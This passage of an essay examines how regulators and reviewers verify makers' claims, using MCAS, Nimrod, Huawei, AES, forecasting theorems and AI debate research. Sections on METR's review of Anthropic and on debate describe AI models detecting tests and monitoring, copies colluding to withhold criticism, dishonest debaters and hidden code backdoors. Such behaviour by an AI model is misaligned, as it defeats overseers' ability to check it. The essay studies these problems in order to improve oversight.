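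Some FAA officials had heard of MCAS, but information about it had reached separate groups in pieces, and no group could easily see what they meant together. The reviewers thought the FAA's technical staff would probably have demanded a formal paper on this new use of the stabilizer if they had known the details. In his covering letter, the team's chair, Christopher Hart, asked whether poor communication was partly why nobody had dealt with the consequences when MCAS changed from a "relatively benign system" into a "much more aggressive" one.

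The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that even Boeing's chief project engineer for the MAX approved MCAS without fully understanding it. An outside reader might have done better by following MCAS through every document to learn what triggers it, what it can do to the aircraft, what happens if its sensor fails, and what the pilots know about it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review similarly recommended evaluating each change for its effect on the whole aircraft, including its crew.

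They also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the procedure for changed aircraft, which dealt well with single changes but not with their combined effects. Boeing and the FAA suggested afterwards that the certification had complied with the rules, and the House committee's Democratic staff treated this as evidence that the rules were flawed. The staff had a point, because a certifier that checks only for compliance relies on the rules' writers having foreseen every hazard, and some of the rules that applied to the MAX dated from 1967.

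Hart wrote that the recommendations asked whether the FAA could make delegation less bureaucratic, so that engineers on both sides would talk to each other more. They did not address whether delegation was desirable in general. In 2020, a committee that advised the US transportation secretary went further and supported keeping the system. Only one airline passenger had died in a US accident in more than ten years, and the FAA was delegating heavily throughout. That record shows that delegation can work for familiar designs. It is less reassuring about a function that nobody has used in that way before, because the regulator may not realise that it should keep the review of that function for itself.

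### The review before the MAX flew again

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and did not clear it to fly until 18 November 2020. This time it reserved approval of the changes to MCAS for its own staff. FAA pilots flew the redesigned system in simulators and in the aircraft, specialists from NASA and the US Air Force checked the agency's work, and Canadian, Brazilian and European regulators helped evaluate the pilot training. Before the crashes, European regulators had accepted much of the FAA's work on the MAX. Now they did their own review, which also covered the rest of the flight controls, and kept the aircraft grounded two months longer than the FAA did.

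The second review found problems unrelated to the sensor. In June 2019, FAA pilots simulating a fault in one of the flight computers found that the fault could push the nose down in a way that pilots might be slow to correct. Boeing changed the software so that the two flight computers check each other. It also had to separate some wiring that could, in theory, have short-circuited and moved the stabilizer.

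The new version of MCAS compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. Airlines had to train pilots for it in a simulator, which Boeing had worked hard to avoid in the original programme.

This review was much better than the first, but it was also easier. The reviewers already knew which system had failed and how, they had the world's attention, and Boeing could not deliver the aircraft until they were satisfied. Even so, reviewing the changes to one model took 20 months. A regulator could not examine every item in every file this way, so it needs a way to identify the few that need it before a fatal accident.

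### How the Nimrod's safety case became paperwork

A maker can also produce a safety case that looks complete without thinking much about the danger. On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed or leaked and reached a very hot air duct. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), an inquiry commissioned by the British government, traced the danger to design changes over several decades, including the equipment for refuelling in flight.

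The defence company BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod only a few years earlier, with the research company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Consultants' fees were more than £3 million, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*. Haddon-Cave called the case "a lamentable job from start to finish", in the summary reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. He thought a competent safety case would have exposed the danger and prevented the accident.

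BAE's engineers had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", often with a vague note that someone should do further work. When the company handed the project over, it gave the ministry's team the impression that the job was finished, and the team did not read the documents closely enough to find out otherwise. QinetiQ supported the sign-off without having read BAE's reports, and each of the three organisations could point to the involvement of the other two.

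The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record is some evidence of safety, but it has the same weakness as Merrell's argument that someone would already have noticed any harm from thalidomide. Flights made before the RAF added equipment for in-flight refuelling could not show whether the aircraft was safe with it. The assumption also reduced the safety case to paperwork, because anyone already sure of the conclusion would treat an open hazard as just an unfinished entry.

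A bad safety case can be worse than none. Human Factors 101 points out that this one gave people a false sense of security and diverted resources from managing real risks. It also quotes Lord Cullen's view that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves".

Haddon-Cave wanted to replace such documents with "risk cases". Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists his six principles for them, which include being succinct, easy to understand and "home-grown". Shorter documents would make it harder to lose 40% of the hazards in an appendix, but a reader who had asked for a list of open hazards would have found them anyway, so length was not the main problem here. In a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) compared building a safety case to maintaining a motorcycle, which can be tedious or rewarding depending on one's attitude. That is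 probably true of the people who write safety cases. A regulator can't inspect their attitude, but it can pick a few hazards at random, ask who closed each one and why, and then inspect the aircraft.

### Reading Huawei's code from inside

Even an honest and complete file may describe only the design. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, because workers at Boeing's factory had not put back the four bolts meant to hold it in place. The approved design included the bolts, so nobody could have found the fault by reading it. A gatekeeper needs a way to confirm that the product people use is the one it reviewed.

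The British government faced this problem with software. By 2010 British phone companies had installed a lot of equipment from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, and officials worried that China could use it to spy on the country or disrupt its networks. They allowed the equipment but had Huawei open a centre in Banbury, near Oxford, where British engineers could look for weaknesses in it. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre grew to about 40 staff with high-level British security clearance. They could read Huawei's source code, the text its programmers write, and work on the same products for years.

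Huawei employed these staff and paid for the centre, while British intelligence officials guided its technical work and had a say in hiring. From 2014 an oversight board chaired by a senior official from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, reported on the centre every year. Outside auditors examined whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters, and the board was satisfied that it was. Despite Huawei's funding, the centre produced some very unwelcome findings about the company.

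Reading the source code was not enough for the staff to establish that the equipment was safe. Phone networks run binary code, a long series of numbers that a compiler produces from the source and that people find very hard to read. If Huawei had given the centre one version of the source and built the installed software from another, the staff would have been inspecting the wrong code. This could happen as easily by accident, through a forgotten update or a different setting, as by design.

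To rule this out, the centre had to compile the source code and compare the result with the software on the networks. The two counted as the same if every bit matched or someone could explain each difference. But an ordinary compiler may insert the date, a folder name or other details that vary between computers, and Huawei's build process was so complicated that the centre could not reproduce it reliably. In its 2019 report, the board wrote that work on the problem had exposed wider flaws in the process, which Huawei would have to fix before anyone could match source to binary at scale. More than eight years after the centre opened, its staff still could not generally confirm that the code they read was the code running on British networks.

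The centre also reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators in 2018. The software for one product, a mobile-phone base station, contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions, and 304 partial copies from 14 versions. If somebody discovered a flaw in OpenSSL, Huawei's programmers would have to find every affected copy, and they could easily miss one.

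The staff also counted more than 600 direct calls to unsafe functions for copying data in memory, about 11% of all direct calls to memory-copying functions. If a programmer makes a mistake with these functions, an attacker may be able to overwrite other data. Safe versions existed, but in some places programmers had redefined the safe function's name so that it ran the unsafe one. A reviewer who searched only for the names would have passed that code. An outsider can also use counts like these to infer something about code that nobody has had time to read, because programmers who break a simple rule hundreds of times have probably been careless about harder things.

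The board blamed these defects on poor engineering, not on interference by the Chinese state. That is only partly reassuring, because hostile governments and criminals can exploit accidental flaws if they find them first. In 2019 the centre found a vulnerability in Huawei's broadband equipment that officials called nationally significant, though they found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

In 2018 and 2019 the board said it could offer only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks to national security from Huawei's equipment. The centre could not show that the code it read was the code in use, and Huawei's engineering was so disorderly that fixing the known faults gave little assurance about the next release. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its software, but the board wanted to see results first.

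In July 2020 the government told operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The main trigger was American sanctions that cut Huawei off from many chips. Officials expected the company to redesign its products around unfamiliar components, and they doubted that the centre could vouch for the result. Access to one version of a product is much less useful if the maker has to change it faster than inspectors can learn how it works.

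### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

AI developers have begun to publish something close to a safety case for their own models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out an argument in eight claims about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Among the claims are that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the misalignment it knows about would do little expected harm, that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds. Anthropic concluded that the risk was low. Its previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists.

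METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments. METR had more access the year before, when the company also answered written questions and let the reviewers interview its staff for *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

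The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. Their main reason, similar to Anthropic's first claim, was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This kind of reassurance is temporary, because developers release more capable models every few months and each one weakens it.

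Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made them think that the company's monitoring, one of the main safeguards, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

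A reviewer can agree with a conclusion and still reject the case for it. METR had done the same in the spring, when it reviewed Anthropic's earlier claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the company. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

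Misalignment is hard to test for partly because a model may behave differently when it can detect that it is being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument. Such a model would weaken several of the claims at once. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that alignment tests miss a dangerous model 10% of the time and monitoring misses its harmful actions 10% of the time. If the two failures are independent, both happen only 1% of the time. But if the model can detect both the tests and the monitoring, the figure could be close to 10%. A reviewer therefore has to ask whether the layers in a safety case could fail together.

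There is no agreed way to settle such questions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. She worries that people are asking evaluators to verify and audit claims that nobody has yet stated in a verifiable form. A reviewer of Anthropic's report lacks the kind of published limit that an FAA engineer can compare a failure rate with.

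Wider access has since helped METR, though less than one might hope. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported for a Japanese news site that Anthropic, in a 15 October announcement, said it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team. METR used a private version of the risk report and extensive other data for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then.

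Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said the redactions withheld confidential information that could help other AI developers. That is a legitimate reason, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. Even researchers at METR and Anthropic who had seen the evidence were unsure how to interpret much of it.

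## Using rival experts to judge what an outsider cannot

METR could criticise Anthropic's risk report because METR's own staff understand AI models. A gatekeeper without that knowledge can consult people who have it, preferably including some who disagree with the maker. It then has to decide whom to believe, as Congress did when physicists disagreed about missile defence.

### How a novice can choose between two experts

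The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a person can have good reason to trust one expert over another without becoming an expert first. He thought it was sometimes possible, and listed five kinds of evidence that could help:

1. The arguments the experts give, and how well each answers the other.
2. How many other experts agree with each of them.
3. What third parties think of their competence, including their qualifications.
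4. Their interests and biases.
5. Their track records.

Novices usually can't check rival experts' arguments, but they can notice whether each expert answers the other's objections. An expert who always has a reply probably knows more than one who never does. Goldman admits this inference is delicate, because a well-coached witness can also sound well informed.

Counting experts is risky too, because they may not have reached their opinions independently. Suppose a novice has no idea whether a drug is safe, and expert X is right 80% of the time. If X says the drug is safe, the odds that it is safe become 4 to 1, or 80%. Goldman's analysis implies that if a second expert, Y, agrees with X, the novice should multiply those odds by this ratio:

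P(Y says "safe", given that X does and the drug is safe) / P(Y says "safe", given that X does and the drug is unsafe)

If Y has studied the drug independently and is also right 80% of the time, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The odds rise to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. If Y always repeats what X says, the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. The same is true if Y follows X only some of the time, as long as Y is just as likely to do so when X is wrong as when X is right.

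Money can also bias experts. Goldman cites work by Friedberg and colleagues on published studies of new cancer drugs. In that work, 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may mostly fund studies of drugs they expect to do well, so the difference doesn't prove that their researchers distorted anything, but it is a good reason to check who funded a study.

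Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. In 2000 few people could have worked out whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether a prediction was right. Likewise, people who can't repair an air conditioner can tell whether someone else has fixed it. Someone who keeps getting such things right must have relevant knowledge, even if the novice doesn't understand it.

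In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) replies that novices need expertise to apply these criteria well. A skilled industry spokesman may out-argue a real expert. People who reject climate science can dismiss the scientific consensus as groupthink, and it takes detailed knowledge of a field to judge how far its members should rely on each other. Levy concludes that novices can use the criteria only to extend trust they already have, so the criteria are little help to someone who started by trusting the wrong people.

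He is right that debating skill and headcounts can mislead. His objection is weaker when the novice can see the results, as with the air conditioner. A gatekeeper can also make the experts answer each other in writing and disclose their funding, which most novices can't do.

### How an ignorant forecaster can pass a test

Track records look objective, but some people can build a good one without knowing anything. Suppose a gatekeeper asks a forecaster for the chance of rain each day. The forecaster passes if, over a long period, the average forecast is close to the share of days on which it rained. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities would almost certainly pass. But so would someone who said 50% on the first day, and every day after that declared that the weather was certain to be the same as the day before:

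| Day | Forecast chance of rain | Weather | Sum of forecasts so far | Rainy days so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Rain | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 100% | Rain | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 100% | Dry | 2.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 0% | Rain | 2.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 100% | Dry | 3.5 | 3 |
| 6 | 0% | Dry | 3.5 | 3 |

The last two columns always differ by exactly half a day, whatever the weather. After 100 days, the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the share of rainy days.

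The trick comes from an example in Olszewski and Sandroni's *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (2008). A stricter test would check calibration, meaning that it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for other percentages. The forecaster in the table would fail that test, because it rained on only one of the three days with a 100% forecast. But Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass a calibration test too, by picking forecasts partly at random.

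It would be natural to look for a better test, but the problem is much more general. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test of a certain kind that never rejects the truth. He considered tests that give a verdict after a fixed number of observations. Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests that can run for as long as the tester likes, under two conditions:

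1. Whatever process produces the weather, a forecaster who reports its true probabilities passes with a probability of at least 1 − ε, where ε is the tester's tolerance for wrongly rejecting a real expert.
2. The test uses only the weather so far and the forecasts that the forecaster has actually made.

An ignorant forecaster who knows the test can then pass it with probability at least 1 − ε − δ, where δ is as small as the forecaster likes. For example, if real experts pass 95% of the time (ε = 0.05), someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass at least 94.9% of the time (δ = 0.001), whatever the weather does.

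The proof for tests of fixed length treats testing as a game between the forecaster and nature. If nature had to reveal its process first, the forecaster could pass by reporting it. Choosing among several processes at random would not help nature, because the lottery is itself a process with definite probabilities, which the forecaster could report. The minimax theorem, a basic result about games between two opponents, then implies that the forecaster can do almost as well by choosing a random strategy first, so a single random strategy works against every process.

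### How a tester can catch a fake

One way out is to drop the second condition and make the forecaster hand over a complete theory at the start, including predictions about situations that may never arise, such as the chance of rain on Friday if Thursday is dry. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, constructed a test of this kind that real experts are likely to pass and ignorant forecasters can't be sure of passing. But it may take a very long time to reject an ignorant forecaster. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, proved that for every test likely to accept the truth, whatever it turns out to be, an ignorant forecaster can choose any number of periods in advance and probably avoid rejection for that long.

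A tester can also give up the promise that a real expert will pass in every possible world. In Stewart (2009), *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, the tester starts with beliefs about which processes are likely, updates them each day, and makes forecasts of her own. She then compares how much probability the two sets of forecasts gave to the weather that actually occurred. Suppose she says 50% every day for ten days, the expert says 80%, and it rains on eight of them:

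(0.8^8 × 0.2^2) / 0.5^10 ≈ 6.9

The expert's forecasts gave this weather almost seven times as much probability as the tester's did. If it had rained on only five days, the ratio would have been about 0.11. To pass, an expert must stay ahead in the long run and keep making forecasts that differ enough from the tester's. Without the second requirement, a fake could pass by getting ahead through luck and then copying her forecasts forever.

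According to the tester's beliefs, an ignorant expert is certain to fail. A real expert fails only if the tester quickly learns the true probabilities by herself, in which case she hardly needs an expert. But the guarantee that an ignorant expert will fail depends on her starting beliefs, and a gatekeeper may not have sensible ones about an unfamiliar invention.

The most practical solution may be to bring in another expert. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, proved that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test based on their reputations can identify which one. The tester needs no prior knowledge or complete theory, and can reach any chosen level of accuracy within a fixed time. A fake tested alone can prepare a strategy that passes whatever process generates the outcomes, but a fake tested alongside a real expert would have to match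 forecasts he can't predict. If neither expert is informed, the theorem offers no protection, and the tester may pick the luckier one.

### How far this applies to inventions

These theorems concern people who forecast a long series of events, and the impossibility results assume a tester who rules out very little in advance. The theorems therefore don't mean that a charlatan can get any invention through any test. Joseph Newman made a definite claim about one machine, and one set of measurements was enough to refute it. Gatekeepers also know a lot of physics and biology, so they can rule out most of the strange processes that the theorems allow.

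The theorems apply more directly to a developer's risk estimates. Suppose a developer gives a probability of a serious incident for each product it releases. An outsider can score those estimates only after many releases, and a developer that knows the scoring rule may be able to score well without understanding its products. For rare disasters, there may never be enough data to score the estimates.

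They also suggest how to design better tests. A gatekeeper could require a maker to predict a chip's output at hundreds of combinations of temperature, voltage and load, and only then choose which combinations to test. The maker would have to commit to predictions for conditions that nobody may ever test, much as a forecaster does by handing over a complete theory.

### How rival teams chose the AES cipher

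In the 1990s the US government needed a new cipher, a method of scrambling data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The existing standard, DES, used keys so short that in 1998 a purpose-built machine found one in 56 hours by trying them in turn. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was responsible for replacing DES, but it had only a small group of cryptographers and no money for outside research.

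An earlier attempt at a replacement had gone badly. In 1993 the government proposed a secret cipher called SKIPJACK and a system that would let officials recover users' keys with a court order. To reassure the public, it chose five experts to examine the cipher, and they found no significant risk of a shortcut attack. Smid (2021), who led NIST's work on the new standard, recalls in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* that this changed few minds. The experts seem to have been right about the cipher, which people still considered strong for its key length when the government published it in 1998. But in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, had found a security flaw in the separate key-recovery system.

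For the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), NIST ran an open competition instead. It accepted 15 designs in August 1998, published them all, and invited everyone to attack them. The teams were the obvious people to do it, because they had the skills and wanted their rivals to lose. Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (1999), in *Status Report on the First Round of the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, list the results, which include these:

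| Cipher attacked | Attackers | Attackers' own entries | Reported weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOKI97 | Knudsen and Rijmen | Serpent and Rijndael | An attack using about 2^56 messages |
| FROG | Wagner, Ferguson and Schneier | Twofish | About one key in a billion is weak |
| MAGENTA | Biham, Biryukov and Ferguson | Serpent and Twofish | An attack using about 2^64 messages |
| SAFER+ | Kelsey, Schneier and Wagner | Twofish | Weaknesses in how it uses 256-bit keys |

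Most of these attacks were impractical, since 2^56 is about 72 quadrillion. But the new standard had to last for decades, so a cipher with a known shortcut looked riskier than those without one.

NIST's staff only had to confirm these flaws, which is usually easier than finding them, just as checking a mathematical proof is usually easier than devising one. They verified the attacks on LOKI97 and MAGENTA and used statistical tests to confirm a weakness in another cipher. They also refused to let CRYPTON's designers fix the cipher halfway through, because the changes would have made much of the existing analysis useless.

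NIST received no security analysis of some candidates, which was harder to interpret. It could have meant that the candidates were strong or that nobody had examined them.

The rivals were not neutral judges either. These ciphers scramble data in repeated rounds, and extra rounds generally make them harder to break. Eli Biham, one of Serpent's designers, estimated each cipher's safety margin, meaning how many rounds it had beyond those it needed. By his figures, Serpent had the largest margin, at 88%, and Twofish had only 14%. When the margin was instead calculated from the rounds that somebody had already broken, Twofish had 166% and Serpent 113%. The Twofish team was sceptical of Biham's method, and NIST published both sets of figures without vouching for them.

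NIST chose five finalists in 1999 and received another 136 sets of comments. Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001) explain in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* that NIST did not use a numerical score because people disagreed about how to weight the criteria. It picked Rijndael, by two Belgian cryptographers. Serpent had a larger safety margin but was much slower on most computers. The competing teams could supply facts about each design, but NIST still had to decide how to weigh speed against safety margin.

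By 2020 NIST had validated more than 5,700 implementations of AES, and two decades of public study had produced no practical attack on the full cipher itself. But during the competition NIST had underestimated the danger of timing attacks. In 2005 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein recovered an AES key from a server by measuring how long it took to reply. The delay depended on how quickly the processor looked up values in tables, an operation NIST had thought safe from such attacks.

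### A compromised standard and a late discovery

NIST set some standards without a competition. In 2006 it published four methods for generating the random numbers that computers use to make keys. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. The method relied on two fixed points on a mathematical curve. Anyone who knew a secret number linking the points could work out the generator's internal state from about 32 bytes of its output, and then predict all its later output.

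Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, both at Microsoft, pointed this out at a conference in 2007. Ferguson had helped design Twofish and attack MAGENTA. They couldn't prove that anyone knew the secret number, and the method stayed in the standard. NIST didn't advise people to stop using it until September 2013, after newspapers reported leaked documents suggesting that the NSA had planted the weakness. NIST dropped the method from its draft guidance the following year.

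Dual_EC_DRBG had been open to public comment, and outsiders had found the problem. But they had no rival design to promote, and NIST did not have to choose between this method and another. In the AES competition, a credible suspicion of this kind would probably have eliminated a candidate, because NIST had others that were free of it.

Competition doesn't guarantee that rivals will find a flaw in time. In 2016 NIST began another contest, for methods that would resist attack by quantum computers. One entry, SIKE, survived three rounds, and on 5 July 2022 NIST kept it for a fourth as a possible addition to the methods it had already chosen. On 30 July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that broke SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on one core of a conventional computer. Their attack used a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. The idea behind SIKE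 dated from 2011, so specialists had studied it for 11 years without seeing that the theorem could be used to break it.

The review prevented a false approval, since NIST had not adopted SIKE. But the rival teams had much the same training, and few of them knew the relevant mathematics. An invention from an unfamiliar part of science may need critics who don't build similar things.

### Giving experts a reason to be honest

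Cryptographers can demonstrate a flaw to a sceptical judge, but experts in many other disputes can only assert that they are right. In *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) tested whether competition between experts helps in such cases. Participants had 60 seconds to choose between two answers to each maths problem, taken from the SAT, an American university entrance test. They gained 50 cents for a right answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one.

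Before each problem, the experimenters showed the correct answer to two other participants, who acted as experts. One earned money when people answered correctly, and the other when they answered wrongly. Everyone knew this, but not which expert was which. Each expert recommended an answer and was free to lie.

This competition alone did not bring participants with weak maths up to the level of those with strong maths. If one expert says "a" and the other says "b", someone who can't solve the problem learns nothing. The weaker participants caught up when the experimenters fined experts for lying, checked their statements, or let them exchange reasons. A small fine or a 50% chance of a check could work as well as a large fine or a guaranteed check. These measures less reliably raised people's results on hard problems to the level of their results on easy ones.

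The stakes were tiny, and the experimenters always knew the right answer, so they knew when to fine someone. A gatekeeper often learns the right answer only years later, or never. Still, the results support asking rival experts for their reasons and checking some of their factual claims at random, instead of just collecting their opinions.

### Debates between AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed using AI systems as the rival experts. Two systems would argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge would pick the winner. They hoped it would be harder to tell a lie than to refute one. In their first experiment, the judge was a simple program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from only six pixels. It was right 59% of the time when the pixels were random, and 89% of the time when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns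 choosing them.

Later researchers used people as judges. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had human debaters argue about questions on long stories that the judges could not read. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after questioning a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with AI debaters. Software marked which of the debaters' quotations really came from the story:

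| Judge | Accuracy without help | Accuracy after an AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 88% |
| Weaker AI models | 48% | 76% |

Guessing would have scored 50%, since there were two possible answers. Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate when the debaters became more persuasive, presumably because the extra skill helped the honest debater more than the dishonest one.

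However, the judges' main handicap in these experiments was that they had not read the story. A debater could often settle the question by quoting the right sentence. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a wider range of tasks, using AI judges weaker than the debaters. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser assigned at random to argue for the right or wrong answer. But they did clearly better with debate than on their own only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On other tasks, such as mathematics and programming, the results were mixed. So debate may help a gatekeeper more when it has no time to read a long file than when it can't follow an argument.

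In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which many of the judges already had strong opinions. The judges were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate after talking to two opposing AI advisers than after talking to one. But they were only about 70% accurate, which would be poor for a body that licenses medicines.

Another 2025 study, by Joshua Engels and colleagues, gives a more worrying picture of what happens as the gap in ability grows. It used games between AI models to estimate how often a weaker overseer would succeed against a stronger system. The study considered a gap of 400 points on the Elo scale, at which the weaker of two chess players would expect to score about one point in 11 games. The estimated success rate at that gap was 52% in a debate game but only 10% in a game closer to inspecting an invention, where the overseer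 had to find a backdoor hidden in computer code.

All these experiments used models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Stronger debaters may be better at both exposing errors and hiding them, so the old accuracy figures are a poor guide to which effect will be larger.

### When rivals fail in the same way

Two rivals are useful only if they compete. Companies that sell similar products may avoid criticising each other's weak points for fear of retaliation. Two copies of one AI model might also withhold criticism of each other, particularly if their training has given both the same unintended aim. Rewarding only the winner of each debate makes this less likely but can't rule it out if the models have aims other than the reward. A gatekeeper could use models from different developers and plant known flaws to see whether the critics report them. The planted flaws would have to look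 natural, because a model that recognised them could report only those.

Honest critics can also miss the same things, just as the layers of a safety case can fail together. If all reviewers miss the same 10% of serious flaws, at least 10% will get through however many reviewers the gatekeeper adds.

AI models seem to share many blind spots. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, models that chose wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. By Goldman's reasoning, a gatekeeper should give agreement among several AI reviewers much less weight than agreement among several independent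 reviewers.

The hardest case is a wrong argument whose flaw neither side can find. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could construct long arguments in which every step looked plausible. The honest debater could tell that the conclusion was false but could not point to the faulty step, and a judge could not easily tell such an argument from a sound one that an opponent refused to accept.

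Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution in 2025. One debater breaks the argument into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true. They proved that an honest debater can win without far more computing power than a dishonest one, as long as the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in those estimates. A judge could apply the same idea less formally by rejecting any argument that fails if one of its many steps is slightly less certain than claimed. The judge would also reject some correct arguments, including many mathematical proofs, but the proofs can go to a proof checker instead.

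## Who pays, staffs and controls the reviewers

A gatekeeper with good tests and capable experts can still reach the wrong verdict because the people who pay, employ or command its reviewers want it. Capture occurs when a gatekeeper distorts its judgment to favour those it judges or those who control it. Reviewers may depend on the maker's fees, hope for a job with the maker, know only what the maker discloses, or have come to think as the maker does. A politician may also order the result. Boeing's delegated engineers, who checked their own employer's aircraft, faced several of these pressures at once.

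### Stigler's theory and the burden of proof

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually seek out regulation and get governments to run it mainly for their benefit. Suppose a rule costs ten million buyers $5 each and hands the $50 million to five firms. Each firm gains $10 million, which would pay for a lot of lobbying, but few buyers would give up an afternoon to save $5. Stigler thought firms can also offer politicians votes and campaign money in return for subsidies, fixed prices or rules that keep competitors out.

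He tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks took their freight, while farmers with trucks wanted high ones. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks, and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances, on which trucks hardly competed. States with better roads also had higher limits, so legislators apparently considered the roads as well as the lobbies.

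Stigler's theory is easy to overuse. If a regulator is lax, its critics can say that it is protecting the industry from the public. If it is strict, they can say that it is protecting large firms from small rivals who can't afford the tests. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, thought that scholars had become too quick to assume capture, and asked anyone alleging it to provide three things:

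1. A stated view of what the public interest requires, which others can challenge.
2. Evidence that policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's.
3. Evidence that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about.

The last is hard to find because people who influence a regulator rarely write down what they are doing, so this standard will miss some capture. But without the standard, people can treat any decision they dislike as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss also point out that capture comes in degrees, and a partly captured regulator may still be much better than none.

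### Drug fees and review deadlines

Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA substantial fees in return for a promise to decide on most applications by a deadline. By 2008 the agency's goal was to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The fees give the agency a strong reason to finish on time, but they do not buy approval, since the FDA keeps the money if it refuses a drug and a refusal also meets the deadline.

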